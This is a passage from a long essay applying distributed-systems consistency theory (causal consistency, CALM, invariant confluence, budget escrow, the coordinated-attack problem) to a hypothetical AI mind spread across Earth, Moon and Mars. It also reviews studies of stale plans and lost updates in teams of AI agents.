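| Closed past | Updates that arrive late don't change a site's past | At 12:15 the Mars site inserts Earth's promise before its own, so its record of the past changes |

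Causal memory gives up arbitration, monotonic prefix consistency gives up local visibility, and causal convergence gives up the closed past. Giving up the closed past seems to me the least harmful for a mind that has to deal with outsiders. People often revise their account of the past when news reaches them late, but it is hard to deal with someone who can't remember a promise made half an hour ago.

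COPS provides a form of causal convergence that Lloyd and colleagues call causal+ consistency. All sites resolve conflicting updates by a rule whose result doesn't depend on the order in which the updates arrive. By default, the update with the higher version number wins. Lloyd and colleagues present causal+ as the strongest model for fast systems that stay available, but the theorem of Mahajan and colleagues concerns a different model, real-time causal consistency. Viotti and Vukolić point out that the two are incomparable, meaning that neither implies the other. There is therefore no single strongest guarantee that a mind can make without waiting.

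### Changing sites in the middle of a conversation

A causally consistent system can guarantee users an answer only if they stay with one site, which Jepsen calls sticky availability. If users can switch sites at any time and must always get an answer, the system has to give up causal consistency and the guarantee that users can read their own writes. It can still provide the other three session guarantees.

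Suppose Ito, on Earth, is promised the ship at 11:55 and radios a colleague on Mars, who at 12:15 asks the Mars site to confirm the promise. If the mind's own message has been delayed, the Mars site has no record of the promise. A receipt with the promise's version number would let the site detect that its replica is behind, but it would still have to choose between waiting for the update and answering without it. Users of COPS avoid the problem because they deal only with their local data centre.

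### Incompatible promises made in good faith

Causal consistency does not prevent the double promise. Neither promise led to the other, so Earth and Mars can each act in good faith, knowing the grounds for everything they believe, and together still commit the mind to incompatible plans.

COPS can be set up to detect such a conflict afterwards by including in each update the version it replaced. Both promises replaced "no borrower", so when Earth's promise reaches Mars at 12:15, where Okafor is already recorded as the borrower, the Mars site detects the conflict. By then it has already given the settlement its answer. To prevent the conflict, the sites would need a stronger model and would have to wait.

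### Designing minds for causal consistency

Clarke thinks it is important for minds and alignment strategies (ways of getting AI systems to do what people intend) to work under causal consistency, because it is the strongest level a system can maintain despite delays and partitions. He is unsure how well the vocabulary fits, since he thinks low-level reality has nothing like stored items to read and write, although brains might.

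Such a mind would have to record what each of its conclusions depends on. Yu and colleagues observed that memory entries in present AI agents mostly don't include this. COPS avoids the problem by treating everything a train of operations has read as a possible cause. That works for a web page but could cause long delays in a mind. If a thought drew on a million memories, its conclusion could carry 12 megabytes of dependencies, and the Mars site would have to hold it back until the last of those memories had arrived. A mind could instead record only the reasons that mattered, but it would need to know which ones those were.

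An alignment strategy could use the order that causal consistency preserves. Suppose the mind's owners first write a rule that only licensed pilots may borrow the ship, and then a permission to lend it that depends on the rule. No site can receive the permission without the rule, however unreliable the network is. If a site also reads the two together, it can never lend the ship under the permission alone. If the owners wrote the permission first, the Mars site could act on it before the rule arrived. The owners would therefore have to state every limit before granting the power it restricts.

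Clarke adds that all this might happen naturally if an agent is trained in a distributed environment. He offers no evidence, and I doubt it would happen reliably. For training to teach an agent to hold back conclusions whose grounds are missing, such cases would have to come up often enough to affect its performance, and messages seldom arrive in the wrong order in a well-run network.

A more serious difficulty for alignment is that the guarantees described so far assume that all sites follow the rules. Mahajan and colleagues also considered Byzantine failures, in which a site may do anything, including lie. Suppose someone takes over the Moon site and makes it report a crack to Earth, then report a repaired dock to Mars as if the first report did not exist. When Earth and Mars exchange updates, they find two conflicting continuations of the Moon site's history. Fork-causal consistency, which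 is weaker than causal consistency, still requires honest sites to see each site's operations as a single sequence. To satisfy it, Earth and Mars must permanently refuse some of each other's updates. Mahajan and colleagues proved that no always-available, one-way convergent system can guarantee fork-causal consistency or anything stronger if sites may lie.

They propose a weaker model that treats a lying site as several separate sites, each with its own coherent history. With n honest sites and k faulty ones, there are at most n × 2ᵏ⁻¹ such histories, or two for a mind with one faulty site out of three. Earth and Mars could then keep sharing everything they know, including both of the Moon site's histories, but they would need some other way to find out whether the hull was cracked.

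## Which level of agreement coherent agency needs

Under causal consistency, the parts of a mind on Earth and Mars can still promise the same ship to two borrowers. Whether that makes the mind less of a single agent depends on why an agent needs to be unified.

### Korsgaard on acting with one body

In *Personal Identity and the Unity of Agency* (1989), the philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that the reason for unity is practical. She is replying to Derek Parfit, who holds that a person is just a brain, a body and a series of related physical and mental events, with no deeper self behind them. Korsgaard grants this for the sake of argument and looks for the source of unity in action. If the two halves of a brain disagreed and each sent its own orders to the limbs, the two halves of the body would try to do different things and neither plan would succeed. The halves of the brain have to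 settle their differences because "you have only one body with which to act".

A second source of unity is the standpoint from which a person deliberates. Someone with conflicting desires chooses between them for reasons, rather than waiting to see which is strongest, and so identifies with some principle of choice. Korsgaard extends the argument over time by pointing out that careers, friendships and plans take years, so people who pursue them have to treat their future selves as the same agent.

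Anomaly (2008), in *Personal Identity and Practical Reason*, defends Parfit. A rewarding project can last only a few weeks, so the argument from projects supports unity only while some project lasts, and Parfit could accept that. Anomaly also attacks Korsgaard's view that the practical and theoretical ways of seeing ourselves are equally legitimate. Taken literally, her view means that Picasso at 75 could both be and not be the same person as Picasso at 25. If Korsgaard makes truth relative to a standpoint, we can never describe ourselves as we really are. If she means only that believing in our unity is useful, Parfit's theory could still be true. Anomaly adds that practical reasoning relies on theoretical facts, as when somebody chooses a train to Brooklyn.

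These objections mostly concern unity over time and don't refute the argument about conflicting orders to one body. But that argument changes when an agent has several bodies. Contradictory orders to a single body fail at once, whereas two bodies can each carry out one of them. For example, the body on Earth can promise the ship to Ito while the body on Mars promises it to Okafor, and the conflict causes no problem until both borrowers arrive at the dock.

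Korsgaard holds that the human body is the unit of action only "given the technology we have now", and that two people who communicate can become a single agent for one activity. She compares a person to a state, which has procedures for resolving conflicts and gives certain decisions authority over all its citizens, rather than to a nation, which has a shared history and traditions. A state remains one state even when its officials act in many places at once.

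For a mind on three worlds, the pressure towards unity comes from whatever its actions have in common, such as a single ship or bank account, and disappears where two sites' actions have nothing in common. Having the same principles at every site isn't enough to prevent conflicts, since Earth and Mars could apply the same principle to different information and promise the ship twice. The level of agreement needed should therefore be worked out for each function rather than for the mind as a whole, and computer scientists have two tests that help with this.

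### The CALM theorem

The first test comes from the CALM theorem, whose name stands for "consistency as logical monotonicity". Hellerstein and Alvaro (2019), in *Keeping CALM*, call a program P monotonic if, for any two sets of inputs S and T,

S ⊆ T implies P(S) ⊆ P(T).

The CALM theorem states that a program has a consistent distributed implementation without coordination if and only if it is monotonic, meaning that more information may add to its conclusions but never removes any. "Consistent" has yet another meaning here, namely that the outcome doesn't depend on the order in which messages arrive.

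Hellerstein and Alvaro compare deadlock detection with garbage collection. In a deadlock, two programs each wait for the other to finish. A machine that finds such a loop can report it immediately, because no further information will make the loop disappear. A garbage collector deletes objects that nothing refers to any more. It has to establish that no machine still refers to an object, so it can't safely delete the object until it has heard from all of them.

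One half of the theorem is easy to see, since a program that only accumulates conclusions will reach the same ones whatever order its data arrive in. The other half requires distinguishing coordination from the ordinary delivery of data. Ameloot and colleagues proved the theorem for networks of machines that run database queries. They count a message as coordination if the program needs it however the data are distributed, even when one machine already has everything. For example, a Mars site that had every existing report about the ship would still have to ask the other sites whether there were more.

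This second half depends on messages taking an unpredictable time. *A Datalog-based Computational Model for Coordination-free, Data-Parallel Systems* (2014) shows that it fails for machines that work in synchronized rounds and broadcast to one another. When a round ends, a machine that has received no message can conclude that none was sent. With reliable clocks and links, the Mars site could infer from twenty minutes of silence that nobody had found a crack by the time the silence began, but it would have to wait the full twenty minutes.

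*Complete CALM* (Hellerstein, 2026) extends the theorem to tasks with several acceptable outcomes. Hellerstein defines a commitment as a decision that rules out an outcome that isn't included in any of the remaining ones. Suppose two of three voters have voted for different candidates. Announcing that nobody has a majority yet rules nothing out, but closing the polls does. Choosing one of two candidates for a post is also a commitment. A task's separate runs can always be reconciled exactly when the task needs no commitments. But a participant can make a commitment without consulting anyone if nobody else is ever allowed to make it, as when a voter casts her own ballot.

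### Invariant confluence

The second test applies directly to invariants. In *Coordination Avoidance in Database Systems (Extended Version)*, Bailis, Fekete and colleagues (2014) consider two sites that start from a common state and act separately, each keeping the invariant in its own copy of the data. A set of operations is invariant confluent if merging the two resulting states always produces a state that satisfies the invariant. Bailis and colleagues proved that sites can always act without coordination, keep the invariant and still converge if and only if their operations pass this test. If some merge breaks the invariant, a site can't detect without coordination whether the other has already taken a conflicting action.

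Whether an operation is safe depends on both the operation and the invariant. Deleting an employee's record can't give two employees the same number, so deletion is safe for the rule that numbers are unique. It isn't safe for a rule that the company must always have at least one employee, because two sites could each delete a different one of the last two.

The two tests give these results for five functions of the mind:

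| Function | Can news from another site upset a local result? | What is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering evidence | No | Eventual consistency |
| Withdrawing a belief | Yes | Eventual consistency for the record, coordination before an irreversible act |
| Keeping a promise unique | Yes | One site that makes all such promises, or coordination |
| Holding to a shared budget | Yes | Shares fixed in advance, or coordination |
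| Choosing one plan out of two | Yes | One site that chooses, or coordination |

Evidence is easy to gather because the sites only add reports to a shared collection. Weighing it is different because a new report may raise or lower the odds that the hull is sound. But if those odds depend only on which reports a site has, two sites with the same reports will calculate the same odds.

To withdraw a belief, the mind can borrow a method that Hellerstein and Alvaro describe for online shopping carts. Each replica keeps a set of added items and a set of deleted items, and both sets only grow. The replicas eventually agree on the cart's contents, but a customer who checks out too early may buy something she has deleted. In a later design, the customer's browser sends a list of all its changes with the order, and the replica waits until it has processed every one. That works because a single browser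 made all the changes. The Mars site could not write such a list for the ship, because the Moon site may have withdrawn its belief in the hull and the news may not have reached Mars.

The promise of the ship fails the merge test. Earth can validly add Ito to an empty list of borrowers while Mars adds Okafor to its own empty copy, but the merged list has two names. Bailis and colleagues found that uniqueness is easier to keep when the system may choose the value. For example, replicas can give out employee numbers without coordination if each has its own range. If the settlement on Mars would accept the ship in any month, Earth could promise the odd months and Mars the even ones. If the settlement insists on April, the sites have to coordinate or let only one of them promise that month.

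A choice between two plans may not have such a solution. Suppose the ship can take either an expedition to Ceres or medicine to Mars. The sites could agree beforehand to prefer medicine whenever it is ready, but they would have to apply the rule to the same information. If Earth has heard that the medicine is delayed and Mars hasn't, the same rule produces different plans. A rule that ignored all later news would avoid the conflict, but would sometimes send an empty ship.

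### Dividing a budget in advance

Suppose the mind has 100 units of money in an account shared by its sites on Earth and Mars. Each site sees a balance of 100 and spends 80 before hearing from the other. Together they spend 160, which overdraws the account by 60. If the sites merged their records by keeping only the latest balance, the account would show 20 instead of -60.

*Global Coherence* (2026) describes the same problem in teams of AI agents. More careful checking by each agent can't solve it, because no agent can see the total. One solution is a single ledger that approves every purchase. The other is to divide the budget B beforehand into shares Bᵢ, one for each site, with a sum of at most B. If each site's spending sᵢ stays within its own share, then

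Σ sᵢ ≤ Σ Bᵢ ≤ B.

With 50 units each, Earth and Mars can't overspend, however long they are out of contact. Database researchers call this method escrow. The sites have to agree on the shares at some point, but they can do it when nothing is urgent.

They can also adjust the shares later. In *Extending Eventually Consistent Cloud Databases for Enforcing Numeric Invariants* (2015), each replica's right to spend equals its recorded income, plus the rights it has received from others, minus the rights it has given away or used. If Mars needs 80 units and Earth hasn't spent anything, Earth can cut its share to 20 and send Mars the right to spend 30 more. The request and the transfer together take 40 minutes. If the transfer gets lost, neither site can use the 30 units until Earth repeats the message, but the sites still can't overspend the budget.

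Division has several limits. With shares of 50, neither site can make its purchase of 80, though the mind could afford one. The sites avoid an overdraft by giving up both purchases, and they can't correct the shares during a blackout. Keeping a common reserve wouldn't solve the problem either. Zhu and Wang (2026) proved in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that a unit belonging to neither side can't remain available to both during a partition. Each side would have to allow the purchase without knowing whether the other had already spent the unit.

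Some things can't usefully be divided. Half a right to lend the ship in April is worthless, and giving one site the whole right makes that site the owner. Shares are also hard to take back. If a lender withdraws 40 of the 100 units, Earth can cancel its unspent share, but Mars may spend its full 50 before the news arrives.

A site may not even know whether it has spent its money. Suppose Mars orders a part and gets no confirmation. It assumes that the order has failed and spends the money on something else, after which the first order goes through. Zhu and Wang prevent this by keeping the money for such an order out of use until there is proof of what happened, or writing it off for good. In their accounts,

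available + in transit + reserved + quarantined + committed + forfeited = issued,

where "quarantined" money belongs to orders whose outcome is uncertain. Elapsed time alone never makes that money available again.

### The coordinated attack

All these methods stop sites from acting against each other, but getting them to act together can be harder. Suppose sites on Earth and Mars have to change the code they use on their radio link. If only one of them changes it, they lose contact.

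*Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment* (Halpern and Moses, 1990) analyses a well-known puzzle of this kind, the coordinated attack. Two generals on separate hills will win if they attack simultaneously, but either will lose by attacking alone. They can communicate only by a messenger, who takes an hour and may be captured. General A proposes to attack at dawn. A won't attack without knowing that the proposal arrived, so B sends a confirmation. But B won't attack without knowing that the confirmation arrived, and so on.

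No number of messages can guarantee a joint attack. Suppose some plan guaranteed one after k + 1 delivered messages. The sender of the last message attacks without knowing whether it arrived. Since neither general ever attacks alone, the other must attack even if the message didn't arrive, so k messages would have been enough. Repeating the argument leads to a plan that works with no messages, which is impossible because B would never have heard of the attack.

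Halpern and Moses explain the result with a hierarchy of group knowledge. A group has distributed knowledge of a fact if someone who knew everything that its members know would know the fact. Above this come the states in which some member knows it, everyone knows it (written E), and everyone knows that everyone knows it (E²). A fact φ is common knowledge, written C, if this continues without end:

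Cφ = Eφ ∧ E²φ ∧ E³φ ∧ …

The double promise of the ship passes through the lower of these levels. At 12:10 Earth knows about the promise to Ito and Mars knows about the promise to Okafor, so the mind has only distributed knowledge that it has promised the ship twice. Mars discovers the conflict at 12:15, and by 12:30 every site knows about it. Each further message can add at most one level.

The generals need common knowledge, because a plan that guarantees a joint attack also guarantees that each knows the other is attacking, knows that the other knows it, and so on. According to *Common knowledge revisited*, Halpern and Moses proved that if messages may get lost, nothing can become common knowledge unless it would do so without any communication. Even guaranteed delivery isn't enough, because common knowledge requires the sites to be able to act at exactly the same moment, which no practical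 system can ensure.

Joint action usually needs less than this. Halpern and Moses describe weaker forms of common knowledge, for actions that all members take eventually or within a fixed time of one another. Even these require more reliable links than the generals have. If every message might be lost, the argument about the last message still applies, and no plan can guarantee that both generals attack, even at different times. But if repeated messages are certain to arrive eventually, Earth can change the code knowing that Mars will follow. If they arrive within a known time d, Earth can schedule the change more than d ahead, and the two changes will differ only by the error in the clocks. The sites can cover that gap by accepting both codes for a while.

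Keeping a promise unique needs even less agreement. Suppose Earth alone has the right to lend the ship and wants to hand that right to Mars. Earth stops lending, then sends a message, and Mars starts lending only when the message arrives. If it never arrives, nobody can lend the ship, so it still can't be promised twice. Mars has to know that Earth has given up the right, but Earth doesn't have to know that Mars knows. The generals' problem is harder because either both generals must act or neither can, whereas the mind only has to keep two sites from both lending the ship.

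### Strong agreement everywhere or only for commitments

The best argument for strong agreement everywhere is that a mind may not know all its own invariants. Invariant confluence protects only the rules that somebody has stated, so Bailis and colleagues advise anyone who can't state them all to use serializable transactions. If each transaction is sound by itself, running them as if one at a time preserves all the rules, including those nobody wrote down. A mind would struggle to list everything a promise might conflict with, and every new promise adds to the list. Outsiders trying to extract two incompatible commitments would also focus on whatever the list omits.

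However, coordination requires waiting, and at interplanetary distances this would delay every train of thought that used a shared item. Bailis and colleagues calculated that coordinating across all eight of Amazon's data-centre locations would limit a database to about two conflicting transactions per second. They also found that ten of the twelve invariants in a standard test modelled on a wholesale supplier needed no coordination. The other two concerned the numbering of orders, and a single server could assign the numbers for each sales district. On 200 servers, their design handled 12.7 million new orders a second, 25 times the previous best. In nine of fourteen other workloads, the transactions didn't involve any invariants.

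These figures show how much coordination can be unnecessary, but they come from businesses that had written their rules down. Nobody has made a similar count for a mind, whose rules may be vaguer and more entangled.

Strong agreement about reads and writes can also fail to secure coherent agency. Even a linearizable mind can promise the ship twice if two sites both check the list of promises before either adds to it. A mind that is otherwise only eventually consistent can avoid this by leaving every promise of the ship to the Moon site, as long as that site checks its own list. By Korsgaard's practical standard, the second mind is more unified in the matter of the ship, although its overall consistency model is weaker. It still needs strong agreement, but only about one list at one site. This is a problem for the idea that a mind's degree of unity is simply the strongest model it satisfies,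 because its invariants and the division of authority between its sites matter too.

The case for strong agreement on a few commitments is therefore the better one, provided the mind has a safe way to handle actions it hasn't analysed. Bailis and colleagues suggest treating any unfamiliar combination of operation and invariant as unsafe until somebody has checked it. A mind could likewise act at once when it knows that separate decisions will be compatible, and otherwise wait or give only provisional answers. It would then be slow in new situations, including emergencies it hadn't prepared for.

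## Out-of-date plans and lost updates in present teams of AI agents

Teams of AI agents give researchers a first chance to measure what happens when parts that share beliefs and plans work at the same time. The agents are language models that can read and change files, databases and notes. Whatever an agent reads stays in its context, the text it works from, so the context is a replica that doesn't change when the original does.

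Yu and colleagues divide the problem of keeping such memory consistent into two parts. The first is deciding when one agent's writes become visible to the others and in what order, which is what consistency models specify. The second is deciding what an agent should do with records that conflict or are out of date. They argue that both are harder than in hardware because the records can conflict in meaning and their dependencies are mostly undeclared.

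### Changes that arrive during a thought

Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, models an agent's work as a cycle of reading, generating and writing. In Khan's example, an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and spends several seconds drafting a flight reservation. Meanwhile another agent changes the date to 21 June, and the first agent books the flight for the 14th. Khan calls this stale generation. It occurs when one agent reads an item at time r and finishes writing at time w, while another agent gives the item a different value at a time w′, with

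r < w′ < w.

All the agents in this model share one store, with no replicas and no signal delay, so every read returns the latest value. The belief still goes stale because generation takes seconds or minutes. This counts against synchronizing a large mind by slowing its thinking, because slower thinking would lengthen the time between reading a belief and acting on it.

Khan defines five levels, each of which rules out one more anomaly than the level before.

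| Level | Anomaly it newly rules out |
|---|---|
| L0 | None |
| L1 | Stale generation |
| L2 | A result survives after the plan it rests on has been withdrawn |
| L3 | An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it gave |
| L4 | An agent plans to use a tool that disappears before it acts |

This is the hierarchy that *Always-On Agents* cited as the first of its kind. Khan claims less, describing the anomalies as relatives of familiar database problems and the machine-checked proofs as the contribution. The order of the levels is one of 24 that would work equally well. The levels also don't measure agreement between copies, since there is only one copy. They don't cover a fifth anomaly, in which two agents read different values from different replicas.

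Khan tested how often stale generation happens by running 100 sessions of each of three tasks with gpt-4o, a model from 2024. The rate was 1 percent when an executor worked strictly after a planner, 35 percent when three agents handled a support ticket, and 100 percent when an editor and a reviewer both had to read a document before either wrote. Khan designed the planning task to suppress stale generation and the editing task to guarantee it, so only the 35 percent rate is much evidence of how often it happens, and that rate comes from a single arrangement of three agents.

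A stale belief doesn't always change what an agent does. Khan reran some of the decisions with the current value instead of the stale one. The reviewer's verdict changed in all 43 cases, and the engineer's solution to the ticket changed in 18 of 33. The editor's text changed in none of 100, because the editor was writing a definition that didn't depend on what it had read. So counting a mind's stale replicas would overstate how often its sites act wrongly.

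Two standard methods prevent stale generation. With locking, an agent reserves an item before using it and keeps other agents out until it has finished. With gpt-4o, this cost up to 1.6 times as much as using no protection, and with Claude Sonnet 4.5 up to 2.3 times as much. The other method lets agents work freely but rejects an agent's write if anything the agent read has since changed. This raised the amount of text the models processed by about 8 percent on one task and made no clear difference on the others. When many agents competed for the same items, each rejection led to about one repeated generation.

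A weaker version of the second method checked only agents that wrote something. It missed stale generation in 3 percent of the ticket sessions, where an agent read an old version of the ticket and passed on its conclusion without recording it. The same kind of check could miss a site that passes on a conclusion in conversation.

To test L2, Khan had one agent make a plan, another carry it out and a supervisor decide whether to retract it. Over 600 sessions with three models, the supervisors retracted 120 plans. The result based on the retracted plan survived in all 120 cases without protection and in none with it, because the protected system records which results rest on which plans and cancels them together. Both outcomes follow from the rules of the two systems, as Khan acknowledges, so the trial mainly shows that the method runs with real agents. The rules did not determine the supervisors'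 decisions, which varied widely. Claude Haiku 4.5 retracted no plans, gpt-4o-mini retracted 15.5 percent and Llama-3.2 retracted 44.5 percent.

The L3 anomaly occurred in LangGraph, a popular toolkit for building agents, which starts all the actions in a batch at once and lets the quickest finish first. In tests with simulated tools, 24 of 33 batches took effect in the wrong order, and one system sent live traffic to a database it had not yet created. Yet the report the agent got back always listed the actions in the intended order. So even a single agent can have a false memory of the order in which its own actions took effect.

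### Lost updates outside the built tests

Khan also searched 600 public records of agent teams at work and found no stale generation. Few of these teams had one agent read a shared item that another agent then changed. Khan's software could interpret only these 600 records, 48 percent of the collection, so the rest might differ.

When agents share an item, updates can disappear. Letta, a memory system for agents, lets several of them use one block of text. Khan had four agents at a time add their next step to a shared plan, and later writes replaced 18 of the 24 additions. Users of ByteDance's deer-flow, another agent system, had reported that a to-do list disappeared at the end of a run. Khan reproduced the fault, in which a later step overwrote the list with an empty value.

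Present teams of AI agents seem to avoid most out-of-date plans and lost updates by sharing little. A mind whose sites share beliefs, memories and intentions would be less of a single mind if it shared less, so tests built to provoke conflicts may resemble it more closely than the public records do. The percentages from those tests still don't apply to such a mind, because they depend on which agents read what, and in what order.

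### Working out what an agent has read

A system can reject a write based on out-of-date information only if it knows what the writer had read. In *S-Bus* (Khan, 2026), a server logs every item that an agent fetches. In one example, an agent prepares changes to a database after reading that the project uses PostgreSQL, and another agent then switches the project to SQLite. S-Bus rejects the first agent's changes until that agent has read the new version. On a set of planning tasks, 590 of 639 writes were based on an out-of-date view without this check, compared with none of 638 with it.

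The log can't record everything an agent uses. Within a single step, only 26.1 percent of the items agents used appeared as fetches, because agents also rely on what is already in their context. Keeping the log for a whole session covers more, but Khan estimates that it still misses over 30 percent of what agents used.

When all the agents wrote one shared text, S-Bus made contradictions more common. It preserved every contribution, including those that conflicted, and all the resulting texts contradicted themselves. When later writes replaced earlier ones instead, 85.6 percent of the texts contradicted themselves.

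### Current beliefs and out-of-date plans

A log of what one agent has read doesn't help when a different agent carries out the plan. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) gives the example of an agent that reads version 3 of a customer's requirements and stores a plan to ship an order. The customer cancels, which creates version 4, but nobody replaces the plan. A second agent fetches the latest plan and the latest requirements, and ships the order anyway.

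For each input to a plan, Chen and colleagues distinguish three versions:

- F, the version from which the plan was derived;
- C, the version that the acting agent now holds;
- H, the version that the input's owner now has.

The paper calls an agent's belief current if C = H (observation currency) and its plan current if F = H (derivation currency). In the shipping example, C and H are version 4 while F is version 3, so the agent's belief is current but its plan is out of date. The opposite can also happen, when an agent receives a new plan before the news behind it.

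Linearizability does not prevent the mistaken shipment. The second agent got the newest plan and the newest requirements, as it would have from a single copy. Serializability doesn't prevent it either, because the mistake could happen even if the planner, the customer and the second agent acted one after another. A mind could satisfy the strongest consistency model and still act on an intention when it knows the reasons for it no longer hold. To prevent this, it needs an invariant that every plan it carries out is based on the current version of its inputs. The Mars site would break that invariant if it learned of the crack at 12:20 and kept loading the ship under a plan from 12:10.

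Chen and colleagues looked for this failure in 30 workflows that ran without any check. In 25 of them, the acting agent had both the new requirement and a plan based on the old one. It followed the outdated plan in 15 of those cases and acted correctly in the other 10. Chen and colleagues defined this measure after looking at the runs, so they treat the result as a reason to test further.

Their remedy, PlanFence, works as follows:

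1. When an agent stores a plan, the application attaches links to the exact versions of the inputs that it gave the agent.
2. Before an important action, PlanFence follows the links to find F for each input and asks the input's owner for H.
3. If F, C and H all match, the action goes ahead.
4. If they don't, PlanFence fetches whatever is new and lets the agent replan once. If the new plan also fails the check, or a link is missing, it blocks the action.

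To find out what had been missing, Chen and colleagues kept S-Bus's checker fixed and changed only the information it received. When one agent both planned and acted, S-Bus detected all 30 changes from that agent's log. After a handoff, it detected none of 30 from the log, because the second agent had read the new requirement but never the old one. Once the application also passed on the versions the planner had used, S-Bus detected all 30. PlanFence, which recovers those versions from the plan, detected 29, and the remaining trial failed to start.

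They then ran 30 live workflows, each with five agents, and changed one requirement after the planning stage. Agents that refreshed their memory only after choosing an action got all 30 wrong. PlanFence completed all 30 correctly, as did a system that kept the plans' histories in one central store. The perfect scores are due in large part to the experiment's design, since the unprotected agents couldn't have known of the change when they chose.

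In a further trial, Chen and colleagues gave the acting agent the new requirement before it chose, and it took the right action in 28 of 30 cases. None of the 30 tasks succeeded, because an auditing agent that still held the old requirement undid the correct action. A mind could fail in the same way if its Earth site cancelled a voyage for good reasons and its Moon site, working from an older belief, reinstated it. Correcting an intention at the site that acts isn't enough if another site can reverse the action.

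PlanFence depends on the application recording the right inputs. It can't detect a change in something that influenced a plan but wasn't recorded among the plan's links.

### Checking before acting or announcing every change

A system can obtain current versions by asking for them before each action, as PlanFence does, or by announcing every change to every agent. Chen and colleagues compared the two over simulated mobile-phone links. These are the median delays per action, in milliseconds:

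| Changes per action | Announcing every change | Checking before acting |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 52 | 143 |
| 1 | 187 | 237 |
| 4 | 403 | 231 |
| 16 | 1,196 | 227 |

Announcing is faster up to about one change per action, and checking is faster from four. In their model of the message traffic alone, checking needs less once the number of changes per action exceeds

ρ* = νd(cᵣ + cₑ) / ((N − 1)cₕ),

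where N is the number of agents, d the number of inputs to a plan, ν the number of checks per action, cᵣ + cₑ the cost of asking about one input, and cₕ the cost of announcing one change to one agent. A mind with very many sites would therefore save traffic by checking, unless each of its plans drew on a similarly large number of beliefs.

A plan can also go out of date while an agent is revising it. When replanning took two seconds and the relevant input changed twice a second, PlanFence blocked all 30 actions. It completed all 30 when only unrelated items changed. If changes arrive at random at an average rate λ, the chance that none arrives during a delay δ is e^(−λδ). With one change a second and one second of replanning, that chance is 37 percent, and PlanFence completed 9 of 30 actions, or 30 percent.

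The same formula puts rough numbers on Hughes's worry about how much the parts of a mind change during a delay. Suppose Mars is 20 light-minutes away and the Mars site checks a plan for the ship with the Moon site. Its latest news from the Moon is 20 minutes old, and its query takes another 20 minutes to arrive, so the plan fails if the ship's condition changes within those 40 minutes. About half of all plans will fail if the condition changes once an hour on average, and about one in a thousand will fail if it changes once a month.

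Even a plan that passes the check can be out of date by the time the action takes effect. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, an input changed in that interval, about 9 milliseconds after PlanFence received the owner's answer. Between Earth and Mars, the answer would already be 20 minutes old when it arrived.

### What agents do with news of a change

A system can also tell the agent what has changed and let it adjust, instead of blocking its action. Liu, Fang and Qian (2026), in *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, tested this with Claude Sonnet 5, GLM 5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model answered 40 questions from a set of files in which a key fact was wrong, and the experimenters corrected the file as soon as the model had read it. Without notice of the change, the models answered between 15 and 24 questions correctly. With notice, they answered between 23 and 31 correctly. All three got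 all 40 right when the system either corrected the old text in their context or removed it and made them read the file again.

More informative notices appear to work better. In *CoAgent*, Lyu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents on ten tasks chosen to conflict. In one, agent A had to repair every service on a computer cluster that ran faulty software, while agent B set up a trial copy of one of those services. A listed the services to repair before the copy existed, and B copied the service before A had repaired it, so the copy kept the faulty software. Both agents reported success. If either agent had finished before the other began, the copy would not have had the faulty software.

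Without coordination, only 13 percent of trials ended well. Locking was barely faster than having the agents work one at a time. Rejecting stale work and restarting was slower than working one at a time and used 1.83 times as much text, because nearly one restart occurred per trial and each discarded an agent's whole task. Restarting was similarly wasteful in Khan's tests when many agents competed for the same items. CoAgent instead notifies an agent of the changed item and its new value, and the agent repairs the affected part of its plan. This was 1.4 times as fast as working one at a time. In five of 100 trials, an agent received the notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

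Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have made the same mistake with the faulty copy, because each step was right when the agent took it. That seems correct for changes an agent can't know about, so greater intelligence alone would not protect a mind with distant sites from such mistakes. But if checking doesn't take 40 minutes, a more capable agent might check again before an important action.

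News of a change helps less when agents also have separate goals. *Passes Alone, Fails Together* (2026) reports constructed tests in which two agents' changes to a program worked separately but failed together 97 percent of the time. An ideal message about the other agent's change prevented 82 percent of the failures. *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (Mediratta, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents do much worse when they write their own messages. In its tests, Claude Opus 4.8 received pairs of requests that called for competing changes to the same piece of code but could both be met. One agent with both requests succeeded 62 percent of the time, while two agents with one request each, working in parallel and unaware of each other, succeeded 16 percent of the time. Letting the two agents message each other recovered only a small part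 of the difference. They wrote about the right things, but they read messages too late or agreed on a design and didn't follow it.

This is the closest anyone has come to comparing one mind with two on the same work, and the more unified arrangement clearly did better. But besides having everything in one context, the single agent had the advantage of knowing both goals from the start. A spread-out mind could have that advantage too, if its sites shared their goals before they lost contact.

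## Reconciling beliefs when separated parts rejoin

Sites that shared all their goals and beliefs before losing contact will have learned and decided different things by the time they regain it. In *Personal Identity*, Parfit (1971) imagines a very short separation of this kind, in which he can disconnect the two halves of his brain at will. Near the end of a maths exam he sees two ways of tackling the last problem, so he divides his mind, works on one calculation with each half, and then reunites them to write out the better result. Neither half notices a break. The half that controls his right hand can see his left hand writing, so it knows about the other calculation, but it is not aware of doing it. On reunion he suddenly seems to remember having just worked out both calculations, each time unaware of the other. Parfit considers these memories correct.

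After the reunion, he remembers both calculations, including the one he leaves out of the fair copy, and he remembers doing each without being aware of the other. If the reunion merged them into one train of thought, he would falsely remember already knowing the first result when he did the second calculation. That would matter if the results agreed, because two separate calculations are better evidence than one calculation and a check by someone who knows what answer to expect. The exam is still an easy case, since the two halves have the same aim and never change the same belief.

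### Finding conflicts and settling them

When Earth and Mars regain contact after a blackout, they must first find out which of their replicas conflict. A common method gives each item a version vector, a vector clock that counts only the changes to that item. A replica with a lower vector is merely stale, but if the vectors differ and neither is higher, the sites changed the item independently.

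Suppose the record of the ship's next trip has the vector (1,0,0) at every site before the blackout, with the entries in the order Earth, Moon, Mars. Earth then changes the record once, making its vector (2,0,0), and Mars changes it twice, making its vector (1,0,2). Neither vector is higher, so there may be a conflict. If Earth reconciles the two versions, the new version gets the vector (3,0,2), which is higher than both, so every site can safely replace its old version.

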